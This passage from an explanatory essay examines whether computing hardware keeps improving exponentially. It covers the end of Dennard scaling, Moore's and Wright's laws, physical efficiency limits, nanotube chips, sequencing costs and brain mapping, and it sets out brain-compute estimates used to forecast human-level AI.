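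Engineers saw the problem coming. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points to a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, with a section on why the threshold voltage could not keep falling. The comment adds that it was much less certain whether anyone would find a way around the limit. Knowing that a limit exists is therefore not enough to predict when a trend will end.

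### Why designers turned to many cores and specialised chips

Clock frequencies had been rising faster than Dennard scaling could support. Horowitz and colleagues found that they doubled with each generation, while transistors became only about 1.4 times as fast. Designers got the rest of the increase mostly by dividing the work into shorter steps, so that a signal passed through fewer transistors in each clock cycle. According to the National Research Council, a cycle lasted 60 to 90 times the delay of one basic circuit in the late 1980s but only 12 to 25 times that delay by 2003–2004, which left little room to shorten the steps further.

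The extra speed also required more power. Power per unit area rose 30-fold, even though Dennard scaling should have kept it constant. Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its i486 would have been in the same manufacturing technology, but it used 23 times as much power. By the early 2000s, processors were approaching 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can remove. The fast growth of the 1990s therefore relied partly on increases in power that could not continue, so progress would have slowed even if voltages had kept falling.

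AnandTech recalled that Intel was talking about 10-gigahertz processors in 2002, but by early 2004 it was promising multi-core chips in its presentations instead. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a Pentium 4 from 2004 with a Core i7 from 2014. The newer chip has about 11 times as many transistors, but its clock is only marginally faster, at 4 gigahertz.

Several slower cores use less power than one fast core. In Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4, power use rose in proportion to performance^1.73. Two cores at half speed would therefore need only about 60% of the power of one core at full speed (2 × 0.5^1.73). But programmers have to split the work between them, and some of it can't be split. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

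Multi-core chips also run into the power limit eventually, because each operation still uses energy. Specialised chips use less energy per operation. Ho and colleagues estimate that one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and that reading one bit from external memory takes about 5, so fetching a 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. A chip built for neural networks can load a number once and use it many times, and it can control many arithmetic units with the same circuitry. The more specialised chips already are, the less there is to gain from specialising them further. Ho and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's H100 devotes only about ten times as many transistors to a 16-bit operation as a bare multiplying circuit needs.

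### More research for each doubling

Progress was getting harder even while Dennard scaling lasted. The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In a 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They divided the total by the average income of American men with college degrees to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year, so growth per researcher, which they call research productivity, fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

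The factor depends on which research counts. It is 8 if firms' spending counts only in proportion to the share of their patents that concern semiconductors, and 26 on a broad measure. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the company's own growth. Some of the decline could come from researchers duplicating one another's work. If effective effort grows as the number of researchers to the power of ¾, the factor of 18 becomes about 9.

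A comment on the study in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that steady exponential growth is an odd standard. Chips in 2014 were about three million times as dense as in 1971, so in absolute terms the average researcher was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year. But Kurzweil's claim of acceleration is about the percentage growth rate, so Bloom and colleagues use the right measure to test it.

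In Kurzweil's equations, the growth rate is proportional to the resources devoted to computing. By that rule, an 18-fold increase in research should have cut the doubling time for transistor counts from two years to about six weeks, but it stayed at roughly two years.

In an equation that Ord adapted from Jones, the growth rate of chip density is proportional to L^λ · W^(−β), where L is research labour and W is chip density. If λ = 1 and the growth rate is constant, L must rise in proportion to W^β. An 18-fold rise in L and a three-million-fold rise in W then give β ≈ 0.2, which means that each doubling of chip density took about 14% more research labour than the one before.

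This 14% already accounts for the help engineers got from better computers. That help may have been real, but while people did the research, it was too weak to overcome diminishing returns. If computers did the research themselves and their total research capacity grew in proportion to chip density, research effort would double with each doubling of density, compared with the 14% increase that was needed to keep growth steady.

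Chip factories have also become more expensive. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, and a leading one now costs well over $10 billion. As long as the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years and a factory's chip output stays constant, the factory cost per transistor still falls by about 29% every two years. If the number of transistors per chip also took four years to double, that cost would stop falling. Slower doubling therefore weakens the financial case for the next factory, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors.

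### Does progress follow time or production?

Moore's law in the loose sense treats improvement as a function of time. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, based on the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. With C for the cost of a unit, t for time and x for cumulative production, the two laws are

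Moore: C = B · e^(−mt)

Wright: C = B · x^(−w)

where B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these and other rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, solar panels, aluminium and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which they had recommended in 2011. They fitted each rule to the early part of a record and scored its predictions on the rest, repeating this for every possible starting year and target year.

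Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Nordhaus's formula, which combined time and production, fitted past data well but predicted so poorly that the researchers dropped it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

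The laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If x = A · e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

C = constant · x^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose cumulative production doubles and cost halves every two years. Then cost also halves with every doubling of production, so forecasts based on time and on production will always match. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of w closely matched m/g.

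The laws' predictions differ when the growth of production changes, as it could if demand for AI chips surges. Wright's law then predicts that cost will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts no change in the rate. Under Wright's law, the fall speeds up gradually because cumulative production includes everything made before the surge. For example, if w = 1, each doubling of cumulative production halves the cost. If yearly output had been doubling every two years, cost would have been falling by 29% a year. If output then started to double every year, cost would fall by 33% in the first year, 40% in the second and 44% in the third, approaching 50%.

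At that point growth is faster but exponential again. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, production growth has to keep rising. Cheaper chips could bring this about by attracting more buyers. If a 1% fall in price raises yearly sales by ε%, then sales are proportional to C^(−ε), and Wright's law gives

dx/dt = k · x^(wε)

This is the feedback equation again, with a = wε, so production grows faster than exponentially if wε is greater than 1. When ε = 1, total spending on chips stays constant as chips get cheaper. If w is at most 1, acceleration therefore requires spending to keep rising, and it ends when buyers reach the limit of their budgets.

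The prediction for AI also depends on whether production means all transistors ever made, to which AI chips are a small addition, or only AI chips, counted as a separate technology. The price-performance of AI chips has improved no faster since 2023 than its average since 2016. This is only weak evidence against a Wright effect, because scarce chips sell at high margins and manufacturing costs can fall without lowering prices.

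Whichever law is better, the forecasts have wide margins of error. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used data from 53 technologies to model Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is the average trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A few unusually good or bad years therefore shift the whole forecast, and it does not return to the old trend line.

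### How much room is left?

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. It equals kT · ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Switching a basic circuit in a modern chip takes at least 30,000 times as much. Present designs can't close most of that gap, because a switch that used so little energy would make constant errors and because chips also use energy to charge their wires.

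Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient present technology could become in practice. They gave plausible ranges for the energy per switch, the number of switches per operation, the length of the wires and the voltage, and sampled combinations at random. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Assuming a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, this is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times.

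A 200-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings, which would take about 21 years at the recent pace of 2.7 years per doubling. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, that would last until around 2043. The range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold corresponds to dates between about 2037 and 2049, or earlier if progress is faster.

The energy limit also restricts how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, compared with $30,000 for the chip. Even if chips were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency as well would bring the total improvement to roughly 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings, if electricity prices stay the same.

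Industry plans imply slower progress than this limit would allow. In the 2022 roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the distance between neighbouring gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, density would rise 1.6-fold in 15 years, whereas doubling every two years would raise it about 180-fold. Names of chip generations, such as "2 nanometres", no longer refer to any such distance.

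TSMC, which makes most leading AI chips, announced in 2025 that its A14 process would follow its 2-nanometre process in 2028. The company promised up to 30% lower power at the same speed and over 20% more logic circuits in the same area. If the 2-nanometre process dates from 2025, energy efficiency would double about every six years at that pace, and density about every 11. Chipmakers also plan to stack the two types of transistor in a circuit on top of each other, probably in the 2030s, which could at best double density once.

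*The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* is more optimistic, forecasting a trillion transistors in one processor package by 2030. Reaching that from the H100's 80 billion in 2022 would require a doubling every 2.2 years, close to Moore's law. But a package can contain several chips, so manufacturers can raise this count without making transistors smaller or cheaper.

### Would a limit on silicon be a limit on computing?

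Kurzweil replies that all such limits apply to only one technology, as the vacuum tube's limits did. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is explicitly restricted in this way. It excludes analog and optical computing, as well as reversible circuits, which would recover most of the energy in each switch instead of turning it into heat. Landauer's limit does not apply to operations that erase no information.

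The reply is correct about the ultimate limits of computing, but a successor technology would not by itself keep computers improving as quickly as before. The National Research Council points out that each earlier change of technology lowered the cost, raised the speed and cut the energy per operation. Computers improved so quickly because these gains came together.

Bloom and colleagues tested a similar argument for the whole economy, that research gets harder within each product line but new lines make up for it. If so, research productivity should hold steady across the economy. They found that in the United States it had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, despite all the new technologies of that period. This is indirect evidence about computing, which improved far faster than the rest of the economy, but it shows that new technologies can keep appearing without preventing diminishing returns.

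Some replacements for today's transistors would have the same main problem. The National Research Council noted in 2011 that many devices then in development still worked by controlling the flow of electrons over an energy barrier. Heat would push some electrons over that barrier too, whatever the material.

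## Can nanotechnology or biotechnology supply the next jump in computing?

Neither field has supplied a jump in computing yet. Chipmakers started building chips in three dimensions during the 2010s, as Kurzweil predicted, but they used silicon, and the change did not speed up computing. Carbon nanotubes have reached the prototype stage in a commercial chip factory, and DNA computing is still a laboratory technique.

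In forecasts of accelerating returns, nanotechnology and biotechnology replace flat silicon when it reaches its limits and also help with the software. Kurzweil expected brain scanning to improve as quickly as DNA sequencing had, until engineers could see how the brain works and copy its methods.

### The cubic inch of nanotubes

In 2001, Kurzweil thought it obvious that the sixth computing paradigm would use the third dimension. Chips were flat, whereas the brain makes up for its slow cells by packing a vast number of connections into a small volume. His candidates included three-dimensional silicon, carbon nanotubes, DNA, optical computing and quantum computing. He claimed that one cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. By his estimate of the brain's capacity, that is 2 × 10²² calculations per second, about the same as ten million Nvidia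 H100 chips running 8-bit arithmetic.

The main difficulty is heat. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the best efficiency that present chip technology could reach, and counting four-bit operations, the cubic inch would use about four megawatts, roughly 30,000 times what air cooling can remove from a processor. If nanotubes were ten times as efficient, it would still use 400 kilowatts. The claim does not violate any law of physics, since at Landauer's limit the cubic inch would use only about 60 watts if each calculation erased just one bit. But building it would require solving the energy problem that slowed flat chips, and stacking circuits makes that problem worse because the inner layers are further from any cooling.

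Cost is another obstacle. If a factory has to make each layer separately at the same cost, a ten-layer chip has ten times the transistors at ten times the price. Density rises, but price-performance improves only if the layers work better together.

### What reached mass production

Three kinds of three-dimensional structure are now standard in the industry. One is the fin-shaped transistor, which Intel began selling in processors in 2012. The fins stand up from the surface, but the transistors still form a single layer.

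Stacking has gone further in flash memory, which stores data in phones and data centres. Samsung began mass-producing chips with stacked layers of memory cells in 2013, and current chips have more than 200 layers. Flash memory largely avoids both obstacles because most cells are idle at any moment, so they produce little heat, and manufacturers etch holes through many layers at once instead of patterning each layer separately.

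AI chips depend on a third type, high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of separate memory chips joined by vertical wires. Manufacturers place these stacks next to the processor, so data travels a short distance over many parallel connections. The H100 uses this memory, and without it the chip's arithmetic circuits would spend much more time waiting for data.

Kurzweil was therefore right about the direction and roughly right about the date. However, these structures arrived in the same decade that the price-performance of ordinary processors almost stopped improving. They extended the silicon paradigm, and the layers that calculate are still flat.

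### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre wide. In a nanotube transistor, the tubes replace the silicon channel that carries the current, but the transistor computes in the same way as a silicon one. Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three-dimensional* (2017) explains that the gate controls the current very well because the tube is so thin. Heat still limits the voltage of these transistors, as it does for silicon ones.

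Engineers first built nanotubes into transistors in 1998. Max Shulaker, Subhasish Mitra and colleagues at Stanford made the first computer built entirely from nanotube transistors in 2013. In 2018 the American chip manufacturer SkyWater began working with MIT to move the technology into a commercial factory, under a $61 million programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA.

In December 2025, a team from Stanford, MIT and two other universities presented a chip from that factory. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) describes it as the first monolithic 3D chip from an American foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. "Monolithic" means that the factory builds each layer directly on top of the last. This allows far more connections between layers than stacking finished chips, the method used in high-bandwidth memory.

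The bottom layer consists of ordinary silicon transistors. Above it are nanotube transistors and resistive memory, which stores a bit as a high or low electrical resistance. Making the upper layers must not damage the circuits below, and the factory can make these layers at no more than 415 °C, according to Carnegie Mellon University's technical abstract (2025). Nanotubes have a different role here from the one Kurzweil described. They are useful because a factory can add them on top of silicon, which remains part of the chip.

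The prototype does about four times as much computing as a comparable flat chip of the same area. Simulations of versions with more layers show up to twelvefold gains on AI tasks, including some based on Meta's LLaMA language model. The researchers also see a path to a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement in the energy-delay product, which is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. If energy and time fell by the same factor, that factor would be about 10 to 32.

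These are large gains from one change, but they are relative to a flat chip made by the same process. That process makes features of 90 to 130 nanometres, and leading factories used it in the early 2000s. The results don't show that the prototype is faster than a modern AI chip, or cheaper per calculation. A twelvefold gain is only 3.6 doublings, or about seven years of progress at Moore's two-year pace. To sustain a new paradigm, engineers would have to keep adding layers at falling cost.

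The strongest argument for the design is that it reduces the energy spent moving data between memory and arithmetic circuits, an argument Yu (2024) also makes in *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors*. Layered chips could therefore be valuable for AI even if nanotubes never outperform silicon as switches.

### Molecules and DNA

Molecular electronics would shrink each switch to a single molecule that connects two wires and conducts well in one state and badly in another. Researchers have measured such molecules in laboratories but have not found a way to wire up billions of them reliably.

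DNA computing works quite differently. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used it to find a route that visits each of seven points exactly once. He made short DNA strands to represent the points and the links between them. Matching strands stick together, so mixing them formed a huge number of random routes at the same time. He then spent about a week using standard laboratory methods to filter out every strand that had the wrong length or missed a point.

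DNA computing is attractive because a test tube holds trillions of strands, each of which can be used to test a possible answer with very little energy. But the amount of DNA required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ possible answers. With 20 DNA letters for each choice, one copy of every answer would weigh over a million tonnes. Each step of filtering out wrong answers is also slow, and training a neural network takes a very long series of steps that each depend on the one before. DNA is therefore a poor candidate for AI calculations.

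### The cost of reading a genome

DNA sequencing is the best evidence that very rapid improvement can happen outside computing. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the history of the series, and DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* gives its last value, $525 in 2022. The pace of improvement changed abruptly several times.

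| Period | Cost of sequencing a human genome | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 4 years |
| April to October 2015 | $4,211 to $1,245 | 3 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 to $525 | 5 years |

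Over the whole period, the cost fell about 180,000-fold, halving every 14 months on average. If it had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, a genome would still have cost about $74,000 in 2022.

The steep fall began when the centres replaced their machines. The older method, Sanger sequencing, reads fragments of 500 to 600 DNA letters. The newer machines read only 75 to 150 letters at a time but process millions of fragments in parallel. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumes that the new machines must read each part of a genome 30 times, and the old ones six times. As a result, the cost of raw sequence fell about 4,400-fold between 2007 and 2011, but the cost of a genome fell only about 900-fold.

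The switch fits Kurzweil's account of a new technology replacing an old one. Progress was much faster afterwards, but then slowed to well below its original pace. If the rate of 2007 to 2011 had continued, sequencing a genome would have cost about a hundredth of a cent by 2022. The drop in 2015 came from another new machine, Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry but ran many instruments in parallel.

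The figures also exclude the cost of most data analysis and assume that a finished human genome is available as a guide for arranging the fragments. They include what the centres paid for machines and chemicals, so high profit margins at a dominant supplier would look like slow technical progress. According to Front Line Genomics, Illumina claimed in 2024 that it could sequence a genome for as little as $200, but a company's best price is not comparable with NHGRI's average.

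### Mapping the brain

Kurzweil used the genome project as a model for brain scanning. Critics had calculated that the project would take thousands of years at the speed of its first machines, but it finished ahead of schedule. He expected scientists to be able to map every neuron and connection in a human brain by the 2020s.

In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It includes more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, with more neurons than any earlier complete map. To make such a map, researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the mistakes, and this took years for the fly.

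Scientists have mapped the wiring of only fragments of mammalian brains. In 2025, more than 100 scientists published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with over 200,000 cells and 524 million connections, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. The map covers less than 1% of the mouse's brain and was part of a $100 million programme that began in 2016. The largest human sample mapped in such detail is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

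The next table compares long-run progress with what a human brain would require. Its cost and recording figures come from Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Recording means measuring the activity of individual neurons in a living animal, which a wiring diagram does not show.

| Measure | 1980s | Latest | Doubling or halving time | Needed for a human brain | Years to get there at that rate |
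|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the largest complete map | 302 (a worm) | 166,000 | 4.4 years | 86 billion | about 80 |
| Cost per mapped neuron | $16,500 | $100 | 5.3 years | $0.01, for a $1 billion project | about 70 |
| Measurements of neurons per second | 1,000 | 20 million | 2.8 years | 17 trillion | about 55 |

All three measures have improved enormously, but much more slowly than sequencing. To map a human brain by the end of 2030, the number of neurons in the largest map would have to double about every three months.

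These long averages may be too pessimistic. In 2020 the largest map covered half a fly brain, with 25,000 neurons, so the record has since doubled about every 2.2 years. At that rate a human map would come in the late 2060s. The main obstacle has been checking by hand, which E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, estimated at more than 95% of the cost of a mouse map. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours to check. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of checking a whole mouse brain at $7 billion to $21 billion. According to Schons, a Google system called PATHFINDER cuts this work about 80-fold, which would reduce the cost to between $90 million and $260 million.

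Schons now considers a complete map of a mouse brain possible in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human brain map would cost around $86 billion.

Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. A mouse brain takes about 80, and a human brain is 2,400 times as large, according to the forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Light microscopes may be faster, and they can now show the connections because researchers can make brain tissue swell to 20 times its normal size.

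Even a perfect wiring diagram would not be a working model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) found that no one had recorded every spike from at least 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings of the 302-neuron worm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. Computing power is a smaller problem. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of natural speed, but they had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse brain scan.

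Schons's optimistic estimate for a working model of a human brain is the late 2040s, with a margin of 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away.

### Nanobots by 2030

Kurzweil thought the most practical way to scan a brain would be from the inside. Billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through its capillaries, examine every neuron up close, and send the results out by radio. He called 2030 a conservative date for this.

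That date came from extrapolating size and cost. Kurzweil estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. At that rate, a one-millimetre device would shrink by a factor of nearly 150 in 29 years, to about seven micrometres, roughly the width of a red blood cell.

The calculation covers only size. A nanobot would also need a source of power, a way to steer, sensors that can identify a connection between neurons, and a transmitter whose signal gets through the skull. Making transistors smaller doesn't automatically provide any of these. Nanobots are very unlikely to scan a whole human brain by 2030, which is four years away. Researchers still record individual neurons with implanted electrodes or with microscopes trained on exposed tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to cover only a small part of larger brains for the foreseeable future,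 so they recommend finding ways to infer activity from dead tissue.

### Have these fields contributed to today's AI?

Nanotechnology and biotechnology have contributed little, apart from the three-dimensional silicon in AI chips. The basic idea of artificial neural networks came from neuroscience in the mid-twentieth century, long before anyone had mapped a brain. Schons notes that language models have a different architecture from the brain. Engineers developed them by training networks on large amounts of text.

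Kurzweil also described this route in his 2001 essay, which suggested training neural networks to understand written language and then having them read all of the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s, which is close to what happened. He considered copying the brain "the most compelling scenario", but AI developers did not need to do that.

So far, AI has helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI. The mouse project's name, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, reflected a hope that brain circuits would lead to better algorithms. In practice, neural networks traced the neurons and helped model how the mouse processes images. Biology has given AI useful data, including DNA sequences used to train models that predict protein shapes. This makes AI more useful to biologists but does not make computing cheaper.

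### Does every information technology improve exponentially?

Other writers have extended Kurzweil's claim that every information technology improves exponentially. The book *Abundance* lists nanomaterials, robotics and medicine among its "exponentially growing fields". Muehlhauser and Rieber tested this in a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. They found that exponential trends are surprisingly common, and that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially at the time. They also thought Kurzweil's emphasis on price-performance was reasonable, since most buyers care about what a computer can do for the money.

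But price-performance did not always grow exponentially either, even for memory and storage, which are information technologies by any definition. Growth in the main memory a dollar buys slowed, as did growth in the capacity of memory chips. The price of the faster memory inside processors plunged in the 1980s and fell more slowly afterwards. The price of hard-drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand damaged several factories in October 2011. It then rose for a while before staying fairly flat.

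Whether a technology is chemical or digital does not predict well how fast it improves. DNA sequencing depends on chemistry, yet for four years it improved far faster than computer chips, and progress in hard drives stalled even though they are digital. These cases weaken an explanation that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote from *The Second Machine Age*, that batteries improve slowly because they are chemical devices, not digital ones.

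A better explanation is that costs fall quickly when a task consists of many identical small steps that engineers can shrink or run in parallel, as with transistors and DNA fragments. Brain mapping did not fit this pattern while people had to check every neuron by hand, but it may improve much faster now that software can do most of the checking. The laboratory work will be harder to speed up. Schons expects AI to help a great deal with some steps, but chemistry and physics still limit how quickly brain tissue can be prepared and imaged.

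## How does a hardware curve become a date for human-level AI?

To turn a hardware curve into a date, a forecaster estimates the computing power of a human brain and chooses a budget for a machine to match it. The forecast date is the first year in which that budget would buy enough computing power. Moravec, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom all used this method around 2000. Their dates for sufficient hardware ranged from 2004 to about 2030 because they chose different budgets and estimates of the brain's computing power.

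If price-performance grows exponentially, the calculation is short. Suppose a brain performs B operations per second, the budget buys x₀ today, and price-performance grows by g orders of magnitude a year. The wait in years is

(log₁₀ B − log₁₀ x₀)/g

For example, suppose $1,000 buys 10¹² operations per second and the brain performs 10¹⁶. With a two-year doubling time, g is 0.15 and the wait is about 27 years. A budget of $1 million shortens the wait to less than seven years. Raising the budget a thousandfold changes the date as much as lowering the estimate of the brain's operations per second a thousandfold.

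### Three estimates of the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain on the retina, because robot vision programs could already do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

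Moravec checked this figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the computing power of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured the fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible.

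Moravec based his date on a $1,000 computer. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, so he expected the hardware to arrive in home computers in the 2020s.

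Moravec had given earlier dates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the 1970s he had put the brain at 10¹² operations per second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s he had raised the estimate to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. His last prediction was 10¹⁴ for $1,000 by about 2030. From first to last, his estimate of the brain's speed rose 100-fold and his budget fell by a factor of a few million. Most of the shift in his predicted date, from the 1980s to 2030, came from his view of what people would pay.

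Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the fastest supercomputer as his budget. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound and worked out an upper bound from the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷. The best supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Assuming that speed would double every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

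Kurzweil also counted connections in 2001, but with different numbers: 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second in each connection, or 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he lowered this to 10¹⁶, which he considered enough to reproduce what every region of the brain does. He also gave a higher figure for simulating the important details of each neuron and connection:

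10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹ cps

Both versions of Kurzweil's projection give 2023 as the year when $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain, 2037 as the year when one cent does, and 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys the computing power of ten billion brains. Halving the estimate of the brain's computing power did not change these dates because his curve doubles in less than a year.

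| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Budget | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10¹⁴ | fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2023 |

Moravec and Bostrom's lower bound share an estimate of the brain and differ by about 20 years, entirely because of the budget.

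### How much does the brain estimate matter?

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that even errors of several orders of magnitude in his brain estimate would shift the dates by relatively few years. This is true on his own curve, where raising the threshold from 10¹⁶ to his alternative of 10¹⁹ moves the date when $1,000 buys enough computing from about 2023 to about 2031. The delay is short only because the curve by then is rising by about a third of an order of magnitude a year and still accelerating. If price-performance doubles every two years, the same change delays the date by 20 years. At the pace of AI chips from 2023 to 2025, about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, the delay is about 17 years.

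| Change in the brain estimate | Delay on Kurzweil's curve | Delay at the 2023–2025 pace | Delay with a two-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | 8–9 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 12–13 years | 23 years | 27 years |

Uncertainty about the brain therefore matters less to someone who expects accelerating growth than to someone who expects Moore's law in the loose sense.

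The second row of the table shows the range that *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) found plausible. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Most estimates use one of two methods. The mechanistic method, which Kurzweil used, adds up the work of neurons and connections. It produced the table's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave it less weight, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also suggest higher estimates than Moravec's.

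A third method sets an upper limit on the brain's computation from its energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which by Landauer's limit is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

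He asked how much computing is enough, which is easier to answer than how much is necessary, since a well-designed program might need far less than a brain. His estimates also assume ample memory and fast connections between chips, which a real machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might lack.

At actual AI chip prices, different estimates of the brain's computing power give dates decades apart. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second on average. That exceeds Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, so his hardware forecast was about right, if peak speed on an AI chip counts as the kind of computing he meant. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ would have cost about $57,000 to match. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2036 and 10¹⁹ in about 2053.

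### Was hardware ever enough?

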